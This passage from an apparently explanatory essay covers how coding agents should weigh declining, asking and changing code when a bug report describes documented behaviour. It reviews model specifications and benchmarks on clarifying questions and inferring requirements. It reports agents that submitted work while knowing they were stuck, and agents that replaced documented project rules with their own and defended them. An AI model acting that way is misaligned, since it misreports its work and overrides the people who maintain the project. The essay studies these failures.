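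Finally, the agent can only compare the responses it has thought of. An optional setting for rounding halves up might satisfy this customer without changing anyone else's invoices. The maintainers would have to agree to support it, but asking them for that is better than asking them to change the rule for everybody.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

Most agents won't write out a calculation like this. They will rely on habits from training. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing the behaviour they want from their models. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, whose current version dates from 29 October 2026, and Anthropic's is its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026.

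OpenAI warns against both reading instructions too literally and assuming too much about what people want. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, its announcement of the new version, OpenAI wrote that models need to understand people's intentions so they can use good judgement where their instructions run out. According to a passage from the new text quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. The model can raise points the person may have overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of their eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made".

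For bug reports, this restricts what an agent may do with p. At p = 0.96, changing the rounding without asking has the better expected result, but 0.96 is only a prediction of what the maintainers would decide. An agent following the passage would prepare the patch, explain why it expects the maintainers to want it, and let them choose. This is slightly worse on average, but it protects well against an overconfident estimate.

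The new version also covers unstated assumptions, in a section on how models should use memories and other context. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, reports that when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should disclose its assumption or ask rather than silently decide. In OpenAI's example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. Asking can be the better choice even if 95% of such changes are genuine. If a stolen payment is 1,000 times as bad as having to answer a question, the expected loss is 50 for paying without asking and 1 for asking.

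Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers so obvious that they don't help with difficult cases. The bank example seems to have this problem, since hardly anyone would argue for paying without a check. The rounding report, where asking beats declining by half a unit, is much closer to the cases where an agent needs guidance.

KIberblick gives two other rules in the same section that would help an agent handle bug reports. The model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and it should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. For example, a maintainer who approved a rounding change for one customer has not approved the next such change.

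The 2025 version said more about guessing. If the user's intent was unclear, OpenAI wanted the model to give an answer that would hold up under several readings, or a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. When acting as an agent, the model was to minimise the expected irreversible damage from a misunderstanding. This is nearly the calculation above, with Lc limited to irreversible damage.

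To avoid trivial questions, that version also told the model to assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want. This is sensible for most requests but misleading for works-as-designed reports. Most people learned at school to round halves up, so an agent that relied on the average person's expectation would always side with the customer.

OpenAI has since changed its rule on side effects from a root-level rule, which no user or developer could override, to a default that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports that one of Anthropic's models judged it to make no practical difference. One part is still at root level. The model must treat its side effects as real, even if it appears to be in a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise.

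The 2025 version compared a model that disagrees with a user to a conscientious employee, who may push back politely but then respects the user's final decision. Mowshowitz reads the current version similarly. An August update between the two versions clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). "Your rounding is broken" is such a premise when the manual describes exactly that rounding.

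Anthropic relies less on rules than OpenAI does. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules and decision procedures, and tries to explain the rules it does set. It wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any such rule itself, and to act well where a rule would fail. Most of the document therefore describes factors and priorities for Claude to weigh. Mowshowitz draws the same contrast, describing OpenAI's text as principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as an appeal to character and virtue.

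For works-as-designed reports, rules and judgement each have an advantage. Anyone can check an agent's output to see whether it followed a rule such as "state your assumption before an expensive change". But a rule such as "ask when something is unclear" gives the wrong result at p = 0.1, where asking is twice as burdensome as the mistakes it would prevent. An agent that weighs the factors can get that case right if its judgement is good, but the quality of its judgement is much harder to check from outside. OpenAI also concedes, in a line KIberblick quotes, that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so the published text describes an aim and is weak evidence of what an agent will do.

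### A decision table

An agent can use the table below after reproducing the behaviour and comparing it with the specification. Each row uses the values from the rounding example (p = 0.3, Lc = 20, Lh = 5 and q = 1) unless it gives others.

| Situation | Response | In the rounding example |
|---|---|---|
| The project has relevant evidence that the agent hasn't read | Infer: read it and revise p | A commit explaining the rule lowers p from 0.3 to 0.07 |
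| pLh is the smallest loss | Decline and explain | At p = 0.1, declining costs 0.5, asking 1 and changing 18 |
| q is the smallest loss, and someone can answer reliably | Ask before editing | Asking costs 1, declining 1.5 and changing 14 |
| (1 − p)Lc is the smallest loss, and the agent has authority | Change the code and state the assumption | At Lc = 1, changing costs 0.7, asking 1 and declining 1.5 |
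| Nobody can answer reliably | Compare only changing and declining | Declining costs 1.5 and changing 14 |
| The agent has no authority to make the change | Leave the code alone, and ask someone who has authority if the question is worth its cost | An agent run by the customer cannot change the rule for everyone |

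## Asking questions that get useful answers

In the rounding example, asking was only slightly better than declining, so a vague question or one put to the wrong person can cancel the benefit. Coding agents also often fail to notice that they need to ask.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers remove information from a task and give it to a simulated user, a language model that plays the reporter or client. The agent has to ask the simulated user for the missing information.

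### What agents gain from asking

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues that human reviewers had judged clear enough to solve. A model rewrote each issue as a short summary that kept the technical terms but dropped most of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages. The agents then worked in three settings: with the full issue, with only the summary, and with the summary plus a simulated user they could question. The simulated user was given the full issue and told which files needed changing. If the answer wasn't in that material, it replied that it didn't have the information.

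All six models solved more issues when the prompt made them ask questions, by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance with full information, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. By this measure, Claude Haiku 3.5 did about as well as Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is much better at coding, so the ability to use answers well seems partly separate from coding skill.

King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, found something similar when they replaced each issue with a brief opening request and left the agent to learn the rest in conversation. Four models running in OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, rarely asked for information and solved 32.9% of the issues on average. With two sets of instructions that encouraged asking, the same models solved 44.1% and 46.9%. GPT-5-mini did slightly better than the larger GPT-5 under the best instructions. GPT-5 did better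 on hard problems but worse on easier ones, sometimes because it asked needless questions or didn't follow up on a missing detail.

More recent models still gain a lot from asking. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. An agent receives an incomplete request, asks a simulated client any number of questions, and then builds the software without further contact. It passes a task only if the software passes every acceptance test. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks without asking, 49% after asking, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% after asking.

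Agents stopped asking questions while the client still had much to tell them. By then, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Agents also misunderstood some of what the client told them. When Li and colleagues quizzed them on the fully explained requirements, 2.8% to 6.4% of the answers were wrong.

The client made mistakes too. A second model reviewed each of the client's 4,418 replies before the agent saw them and sent 561 back for revision. About 300 of those were wrong, although the client had the complete requirements. A real customer has no such document, so an agent should check answers against the code or the manual where it can.

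### Noticing that a question is needed

In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues gave each agent either the full issue or the summary and let it decide whether to ask questions. Ideally, an agent would ask about every summary and none of the full issues. When the prompt only allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the summaries. When told that questions were critical to success, it failed to ask about 18% of the summaries and asked needlessly about 3% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. Under the strongest prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked about 93% of the full issues.

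Those models are old, but newer ones did badly on a harder test. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 tasks, half on software and half on database queries. Trained annotators planted three to five gaps in each task. In 42% of the gaps a value is missing, in 36% a request has several reasonable readings, and in 22% two statements contradict each other. In one software task, for example, one requirement is to show only the strongest confidence rating for each security vulnerability, and another is to keep every rating that applies.

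The agent can question a simulated person, who supplies the missing information only when asked about a particular gap and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Most gaps appear only after the agent starts exploring the code or the database.

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure they call Ask-F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap. Recall is the share of the gaps that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

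Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything. Suppose a task has five gaps and the agent resolves four of them with 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%.

On the software tasks, the results were as follows. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

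| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to decide whether to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The pass rates understate how well the agents ask questions. An agent must resolve every gap to pass, so one that resolves each gap 35% of the time, independently of the others, would pass a task with four gaps only 1.5% of the time. Recall, the share of gaps resolved, is more informative, and it was between a quarter and slightly more than a third.

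Ask-F1 is also a limited guide to good behaviour. It weighs missed gaps against wasted questions the same way regardless of how much harm each does, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest score but passed the most tasks. Every task contains gaps, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would avoid asking questions when it had no reason to ask.

The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs without noticing that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often, but in 45% of the cases that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, it recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. An agent like that needs a rule for what to do when it has doubts more than it needs help noticing problems.

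One remedy is to have one agent look for missing information while another writes the code, as in *Ask or Assume?* (2026). With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two agents solved 69.4% of a shortened version of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, and asked fewer questions on simple tasks.

According to *CONTRA* (2026), that method still misses many necessary questions. CONTRA collects a wide range of possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change what the program does. With a limit of five questions per task, it had the best balance of precision and recall for all four models tested, and it beat Claude Code and OpenHands. Those tests used self-contained programming problems, so they don't show how well CONTRA works in a large repository. Still, an agent can apply the same criterion elsewhere. It would rule out asking the support engineer about rounding, because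 the answer couldn't change the agent's decision.

### How often deployed agents ask

Coding agents rarely ask for clarification while they work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and after about 46% of prompts they corrected its work, rejected it or reported a failure. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that Claude Code asked much less often than Anthropic had reported in its own study.

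A rate of 3% may be high enough. Many prompts in these sessions ask the agent to explain some code or run a Git command, which seldom calls for a question. The median turn lasts only about 20 seconds, so a wrong guess does little harm if the developer is watching and can correct it. Some of the pushback must concern coding errors that no question would have prevented.

Mistakes are harder to catch when handling works-as-designed reports than in a live session. The person who filed the report may not look at it again for days, and the people a bad change would hurt aren't in the conversation. If agents bring the habits of a live session to an issue tracker, they will probably ask too few questions.

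*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models asked the user questions when information was missing. Each model had 100 sessions of simulated office work, all with missing information, and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Some of the gaps were harmless, so the ideal rate was below 100%, but it was certainly above zero. Asking more often didn't guarantee better work. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 11%, though the two models differ in many other ways.

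### What people can answer

People will answer only a limited number of questions, so the agent should know which missing information matters most. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this while developing CLARITI, a small model that writes clarifying questions. They deleted different kinds of information from the issues in SWE-bench Verified and gave 700 of the shortened issues to an agent that couldn't ask questions. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

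They then estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the factors that produced it. As weights that add up to 1, the estimates were:

1. error information, such as a stack trace or the wrong output: 0.340
2. details of how to implement the fix: 0.184
3. software versions and environment: 0.163
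4. steps to reproduce the problem: 0.143
5. expected behaviour: 0.105
6. outside references, such as linked documentation: 0.065

The margins of error overlap, so the order is only a rough guide. The third item was missing from just 3% of the badly underspecified issues that the researchers examined, but leaving it out can cause a lot of confusion. In the GCC dispute, asking "Which compiler options did you use?" would have shown at once why felix-gcc and Guenther got different results.

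An important question is still useless if the other person can't answer it. In the CLARITI study, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano write questions about shortened issues. They counted a question as answerable if the answer was in the original issue but not in the shortened one. Answerable questions tended to have four traits, shown here with examples from the study:

| Trait | Answerable | Unanswerable |
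|---|---|---|
| Asks for evidence the reporter can share | The stack trace | The order in which middleware runs |
| Asks for a precise value | The Python version in use | The best Python version |
| Asks for something small | A ten-line script that shows the problem | A description of the whole architecture |
| Asks for something the reporter can do or see | The output of a test command | What would happen after a refactoring |

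The differences were modest, and only about 37% of the questions from either GPT-5 or CLARITI were answerable by this standard. The true share may be higher, since reporters often know things they didn't write down. Adding questions soon stopped helping because a shrinking share of them was answerable. The same agent solved 36.8% of the tasks when CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per issue and 35.6% when GPT-5 asked 5.1.

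In one issue from the transcripts, a user of the documentation tool Sphinx saw unwanted spaces in a PDF. One of GPT-5's extra questions was whether the spaces were explicit in an intermediate file or came from "TeX glue", the typesetting system's term for stretchable space. CLARITI began by asking for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, which almost any user could supply.

Agents can ask fewer questions if they read the repository first. In Ambig-SWE, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code and then asked about behaviour and failures that only the user could describe. Qwen 3 Coder asked straight away, and used 6.0 questions per issue to get about as much information as Claude Sonnet 4 got from 4.0. Some of its questions were about which files to change, which an agent can find itself. When the user did name the files, Qwen 3 Coder often searched for them anyway.

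A question is also more useful when it offers a specific interpretation. *ClarEval* (2026) gives an example in which a user asked for code to "organize" a list. One model asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Another asked first about the structure of the items and took three turns to reach the same point. A third sorted the list by ascending ID without asking. The first model's question was the best because the user could answer it in a few words.

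### When to ask

Gulati and colleagues also tested how quickly an answer loses its value. They took 84 tasks with missing information and supplied it at different points in the agent's work, whether or not the agent had asked. The table shows the results when the missing information was the goal of the task. Each figure is the proportion of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

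| Tasks | Never told | Told at 10% of the run | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (short tasks using online tools) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| SWE-bench Pro (code repair) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal helped agents a great deal in the first tenth of the run but not at all by 70%. In Gulati and colleagues' code repair results, agents that learned the goal at 90% of the run still did much better than those that never learned it. Late answers remain useful there because an agent can usually rewrite a patch, but it can't take back a message it has already sent. The code repair results therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

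The code-repair figures come from only 21 combinations of model and task, and some tasks were so short that all five points fell on the first action. The dip at 50% is therefore unreliable. Late answers did waste more work, as the number of actions that turned out to be unnecessary rose from 0.7 to 10.4.

Li and colleagues found a stronger reason to ask before editing. They compared agents that finished their questions before writing code with agents that could keep asking as they worked. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 49% of the tasks when it asked first and 26% when it could ask throughout. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 39% when it asked first and 13% when it could ask throughout. The agents that could ask throughout also understood the requirements less well at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that these agents confused their earlier assumptions with what the client told them later. That seems plausible,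 but the study didn't test it directly.

Asking before looking at anything is no better. On the database tasks in HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had only the task description. In SWE-Clar, the agents that asked first could also read the available files before and between questions. The results are consistent with an agent reproducing the behaviour and reading the relevant material, then asking, and editing only after it has the answer.

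### Questions about intended behaviour

A works-as-designed report can be complete. The customer who complained about rounding gave the amount, the result and the expected result, and the manual gives the rule. One of the agents that King and Flanigan tested lists the details it needs, such as the actual behaviour, the expected behaviour and the steps to reproduce the problem, and asks for any it doesn't know. It could fill in the whole list from this report and conclude that it had nothing to ask. To catch such cases, an agent has to check whether the reporter's expectation conflicts with the project's documentation.

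Of the cases in the experiments, the contradictions in HiL-Bench are the most similar to works-as-designed reports. Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to finding these without exploring than it did with other kinds of gap, because both conflicting statements were often in the task description. In a works-as-designed report, one statement is in the report and the other may be deep in the manual, so the agent won't see the conflict until it looks for the rule.

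A second difference is that the simulated person in HiL-Bench always knows which statement should take precedence, while the customer doesn't know this about the billing library. If the agent asks the customer which rounding rule is right, the customer will only repeat their own view.

Every task in the repository experiments also called for a code change, so the answers helped the agents write a patch. This may be why expected behaviour ranked fifth of six in CLARITI. In a dispute over intended behaviour, the agent has already reproduced the result and knows what the reporter expected. It still needs to know why the reporter expected it, which depends on the task they were doing.

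A poor question to the customer would be "Is the rounding wrong, and should the library round halves up?" The customer has already said yes to both, so the answer would tell the agent nothing new. The question also asks the customer to make the maintainers' decision, and an agent that then changed the code would be deferring to the customer's opinion.

A better question would be: "The library rounds exact half cents to the even cent, so 12.5 becomes 12, as the manual describes. What do you use these totals for, and what do they have to match? Could you send one invoice where the amounts differ?" The customer can answer this from their own knowledge, and can object if the agent has misunderstood the complaint. If the tracker is public, the agent should remind the customer to remove private details from the invoice.

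The answer could change what the agent does in several ways:

- If the totals only have to match the customer's own spreadsheet, the agent can leave the library alone and explain how to use the same rule in the spreadsheet.
- If a tax office requires halves to be rounded up, a wrong refusal would do much more harm, and the agent should take the matter to the maintainers.
- If the invoice is wrong by several dollars, or the difference appears in amounts that aren't exact halves, the rounding rule doesn't explain the problem and the library may have a real bug.

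An agent can easily miss the last possibility once it has found a passage in the manual that seems to settle the complaint. In the Brave report about restarts, asking what the user had been doing and what went wrong as a result might have brought the conversation back to the lost tabs.

An agent doesn't need to ask about the task when the report already describes it, as Wecker's two lines of code did. Bargen's comment about opening hours also described a task, and it was evidence of how people used Python.

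The maintainers need a different question, because they can decide what the library should do. Suppose the customer replies that their tax office requires rounding half cents up. The agent could write: "A customer must round half cents up for tax filings. You chose rounding to even two years ago so that totals wouldn't drift. Would you accept an optional setting for rounding half cents up, with the current rule as the default? Until you decide, I will leave the code unchanged and tell the customer the question is open."

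This message gives the maintainers the new fact and their earlier reason, so they don't have to reconstruct the dispute. They can answer yes or no, and the agent would act differently in each case. Invoices stay the same if nobody replies.

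## Inferring what the user needs from the project

An agent can answer some of its questions for a reporter by examining the project. This is most useful when a report is wrong about the defect but right that something is needed. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, give the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment, but the shop's logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost. If the agent adds the module as asked, the shop will charge customers twice. The owner needs each order to go through with exactly one charge.

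The owner wrongly assumed that a timeout means no payment, which is an error in the domain knowledge part of Zave and Jackson's formula. Most domain knowledge is outside the repository, but an agent can find some of it in logs and records of past runs.

### Where to look

A bug report usually mixes a goal, a symptom and a theory about the cause. The agent should work from the goal and the symptom, and test the theory. In the payment case, it could match each timed-out request in the logs with the payment provider's list of charges. It could then simulate a lost reply in a test environment and count the charges after a retry.

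Searching for words from the request can miss the most important file. *DeepDiscovery* (2026) describes a task about retrying settlements that has five relevant files. One of them tests idempotency, which means that repeating an operation has no further effect. An agent's ordinary search found three of the files but not this test, and a search by similarity of meaning found only two. An agent that missed the test could easily write a retry that pays twice. The evidence is a single example from a paper promoting its own search tool.

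Patterns in the code can suggest a need that doesn't exist. In Jinja, a Python library for page templates, several filters return a special "undefined" value when their input is empty. An agent might infer that every filter should do this, and so treat a report about one that doesn't as evidence of a bug. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) presents a tool that tests such a guess by searching the rest of the code for counterexamples. In this case, the tool finds that the pattern does not extend to every filter that takes a sequence. An agent can do the same check by hand before it relies on an unwritten convention.

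### How much users leave out

To study how often this kind of inference could help, Liu and colleagues had annotators read 100 of the SWE-chat sessions that Baumann and colleagues published. In 56% of the sessions, the user's first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Users added useful requirements later in those sessions, and the annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of them from what was already available, such as the state of the project or an earlier error.

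The 52% figure is probably somewhat high. The annotators knew what each user went on to ask for, which makes a request look more predictable than it was. Some of the evidence also emerged only during the session, so the agent could not have used it at the start.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower estimate. In its 61 tasks, a user adds requirements in stages, and the researchers classified 147 groups of later requirements. Earlier requests pointed towards 42 of them (29%). The earlier information also settled the exact behaviour for only 16 (11%), with little risk in building it early. Another 85 depended on something new from the user or on a later discovery. These requirements mostly extend a feature, whereas many follow-ups in real sessions correct visible mistakes, which may explain much of the difference from 52%.

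Knowing roughly what someone wants is therefore much more common than knowing exactly what to build. A customer who complains about rounding clearly wants different totals, but could want any of several rounding rules.

### TiGanEval

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, TiGanEval, to measure how well agents infer what a task needs. They distinguish three sets of requirements:

- **Stated requirements** are what the user asks for, based on a partial and sometimes mistaken understanding. The shop owner's is a retry.
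- **Inferred requirements** are the agent's current estimate of what the task needs. They should change when the agent reads the payment logs.
- **True requirements** are what the finished work must satisfy, including one charge per order.

The benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements. The user's first message covers none of the five in 39% of the tasks, one in 50%, and two in 11%. An agent can find all five from the code, the records or its own experiments before it submits anything. Language models produced the tasks by rewriting fully specified ones, and human experts then checked and repaired them.

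The agent can read and edit files, replay recorded runs, run experiments, question a simulated user and submit its work. If a submission fails, the simulated user describes a visible consequence, such as a double charge, and asks for a correction. The simulated user never sees the list of true requirements.

Liu and colleagues compared three conditions. In the literal condition, the prompt tells the agent to treat the user's requests as the complete specification and infer nothing further. The partial condition uses the same first message, but its prompt describes the user's messages as evidence and warns that the user may be wrong about causes. The full condition uses the same prompt as the partial one, but its first message states every requirement.

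The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each of the eight frontier models met all five requirements.

| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, up to four submissions | Full, one submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
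| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

Each model's success rate on its first submission fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the user's understanding was partial. On the software tasks alone, the average success rate fell from 89% to 23%. The models could do the work when somebody wrote the requirements down. Success is a strict measure, because missing one requirement counts the same as missing all five. The share of requirements that the models met fell less, by 23 to 43 points. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model, and these might do better.

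Treating the user's messages as evidence helped every model meet more of the requirements on its first submission, with gains of 16 to 34 percentage points over the literal condition. But the literal prompt forbids inference, which ordinary prompts don't do, so the comparison probably overstates how much an agent would gain from adding one sentence about evidence to an ordinary prompt.

### Why feedback and planning did not close the gap

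On the software tasks, feedback from the simulated user raised the average success rate from 23% after one submission to 61% after four. But across all 64 tasks, every model remained 16 to 47 points below what it achieved in a single submission with full information. Each round of feedback also came only after the user had suffered a consequence. In the payment case, customers would have paid twice before the agent received any feedback.

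The models often failed to use the feedback. They fixed 45% of the reported problems in the next submission and another 15% in the one after, but left 40% unfixed. They met 84% of the requirements behind these unfixed problems when the instructions stated them explicitly, so they mostly had trouble working out the rule from the complaint.

What the user needs can be much broader than what they report. In one task, the user reports that a program finished reading a streamed response without returning its network connection for reuse. The program must actually close the stream exactly once, whether reading finishes, fails or stops early, and must never read from it afterwards. An agent that fixes only the reported case will probably test only that case too, and conclude that it has succeeded.

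GPT-5.6-Luna did better than GPT-5.6-Sol in a task about a nightly check for configuration changes. Luna's first submission met one of five requirements. When the user complained about duplicate entries in a list of problems, Luna consulted project records it had not read before and adopted the project's rules for such entries instead of just deleting the duplicates. This also fixed how the list handled resolved problems, which no message had mentioned, and Luna met all five requirements by its fourth submission. Sol's first submission met two requirements. Sol then fixed the symptom the user described, but never met more than two.

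Liu and colleagues also tried a planning phase, in which the agent had to investigate and write a plan before it could edit anything. None of the three models they tested completed more tasks with it. The share of requirements met fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It rose from 41.6% to 45.9% for GPT-5.6-Luna, but that model averaged 44.7% over three repeat runs without planning, so the gain may be noise. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan. A planning phase may still help if the agent has to name its evidence for each requirement, but this experiment did not test that.

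### What went wrong in the failed runs

Liu and colleagues read 100 failed runs from the partial condition, covering the eight frontier models and four small ones, and gave each a main cause:

- In 25, the agent replaced a rule that the project documented with one of its own, and defended it in later submissions.
- In 21, the agent ran a replay whose output revealed the violation, but never fixed it.
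- In 11, the agent repaired the reported case and missed the general rule.
- In 10, the agent followed a mistaken belief of the user's although the records contradicted it.
- In 5, the agent never ran the experiment that would have settled the matter.
- In 4, a repair broke something that had worked.
- In 24, the agent broke down, for example by repeating the same call until the run ended.

In the 25 and the 10, the agent made opposite mistakes, trusting itself over the project in one group and the user over the project in the other. TiGanEval includes tasks that could lead to the second mistake, such as one where the user suggests splitting database text at every comma, although some quoted values contain commas. An agent can avoid both mistakes by looking up the documented rule and testing it on a recorded case before editing anything.

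### Details missing from real issues

TiGanEval uses simulated users, with gaps in the users' understanding designed by the researchers. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 163 real issues from 31 Python and Java repositories, and identifies the necessary details each issue left unstated, an average of 4.5 per issue.

In one issue for OpenRefine, a tool for cleaning data, a user reported that importing tab-separated files removed leading and trailing spaces from values even with trimming turned off. The user did not specify whether a fix should also affect comma-separated files. It should not, and an agent that changed the shared import code could break behaviour that nobody had complained about.

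Zhou and colleagues tested the final patch and also scored requirement clarification, planning and coding separately. They used a language model to assign each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. Its assignments matched those of human reviewers in 46 of 50 cases.

The researchers tested 18 combinations of agent and model, which solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. Depending on the combination, misunderstood requirements accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, planning failures for 5.5% to 17.8%, and coding failures for 7.4% to 37.4%. Agents covered the general intent of an issue best and did worse on project conventions and the meaning of data. Codex picked up only about 42% of the details in each of those two categories.

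The separate scores can show problems that the success rate doesn't. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, Codex solved 40.5% of the tasks and Claude Code solved 39.3%. But Codex misunderstood the requirements in 26.4% of its runs, and Claude Code did so in 40.5%, so getting better at inferring requirements would probably help Claude Code more.

These figures may exaggerate the requirements problem. A run that failed at the first stage counts as a requirements failure even if the agent would also have written bad code. The researchers also drew on the merged fix and its discussion, which the agents never saw, so the agents may have had no way to infer some of the missing details. Since every issue led to an accepted change, the scores measure how well agents fill in the details of a change that maintainers wanted.

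### Checking an inference with examples

When the project leaves several possibilities open, the agent can ask the user to judge concrete examples. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, developed this method for writing new functions. Their tool, TiCoder, works in five steps:

1. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests, each pairing an input with an output.
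2. The tool runs every test on every candidate.
3. It picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly and asks whether the output is right.
4. The user answers yes, no or undefined. A yes removes the candidates that fail the test, and a no removes those that pass it.
5. The tool repeats this until it reaches a limit, then returns the remaining programs and the approved tests.

To choose a test, TiCoder counts the candidates that pass it and those that fail, then divides the smaller number by the larger. If five candidates pass and five fail, the score is 5/5, or 1, and either answer removes half of them. If nine pass and one fails, the score is only 1/9. If all pass, the score is 0 because the answer would remove nothing.

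Codex, OpenAI's early code model, got its first suggestion right on 48% of a set of short Python problems. Asking one question raised this to 71%, and asking five raised it to 86%. However, the answers came from a reference solution, which never makes mistakes.

People sometimes give wrong answers when asked what a program should do. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 programmers to find the correct program, if there was one, among an AI tool's suggestions. They succeeded 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time when they first used it to accept or reject two examples of input and output. When they had to supply the outputs themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without TiCoder. In one task, half of them gave the wrong output for an example that everyone had judged correctly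 when the output was shown. A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard the correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip an example.

For the customer who expected 12.5 cents to round to 13, at least three rules would give that result:

| Example | Round each charge, halves up | Round each charge, halves away from zero | Add the charges, then round the total, halves up |
|---|---|---|---|
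| One charge of 13.5 cents | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Two charges of 12.5 cents | 26 | 26 | 25 |
| A refund of 12.5 cents | −12 | −13 | −12 |

Asking about 13.5 cents would be useless because all three rules round it the same way. The agent could instead ask, "If an invoice has two charges of 12.5 cents, should the total be 26 cents?" If the customer says no and expects 25, the library rounds too early for their purposes. Rounding each half-cent up, as the customer requested, would raise the total from 24 to 26 cents, which would still be wrong. If the customer says yes, the refund example distinguishes between the two remaining rules.

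The customer's answers establish only what the customer needs, not what the library should do. TiCoder assumes that only the user's intent counts, which is reasonable for a new function. In an existing library, accepting 13 as the right result for 12.5 cents would eliminate the documented behaviour from the candidates. The agent should therefore put the approved examples in the customer's own tests or in a proposal to the maintainers, and leave the library's tests unchanged. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, lists as an open problem how to capture what should change in existing code and fit it to the specifications already there. Lahiri also notes that only the user can confirm that a formal statement of intent is correct. When a library has many users, one customer cannot confirm it for the others.

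### When inference goes too far

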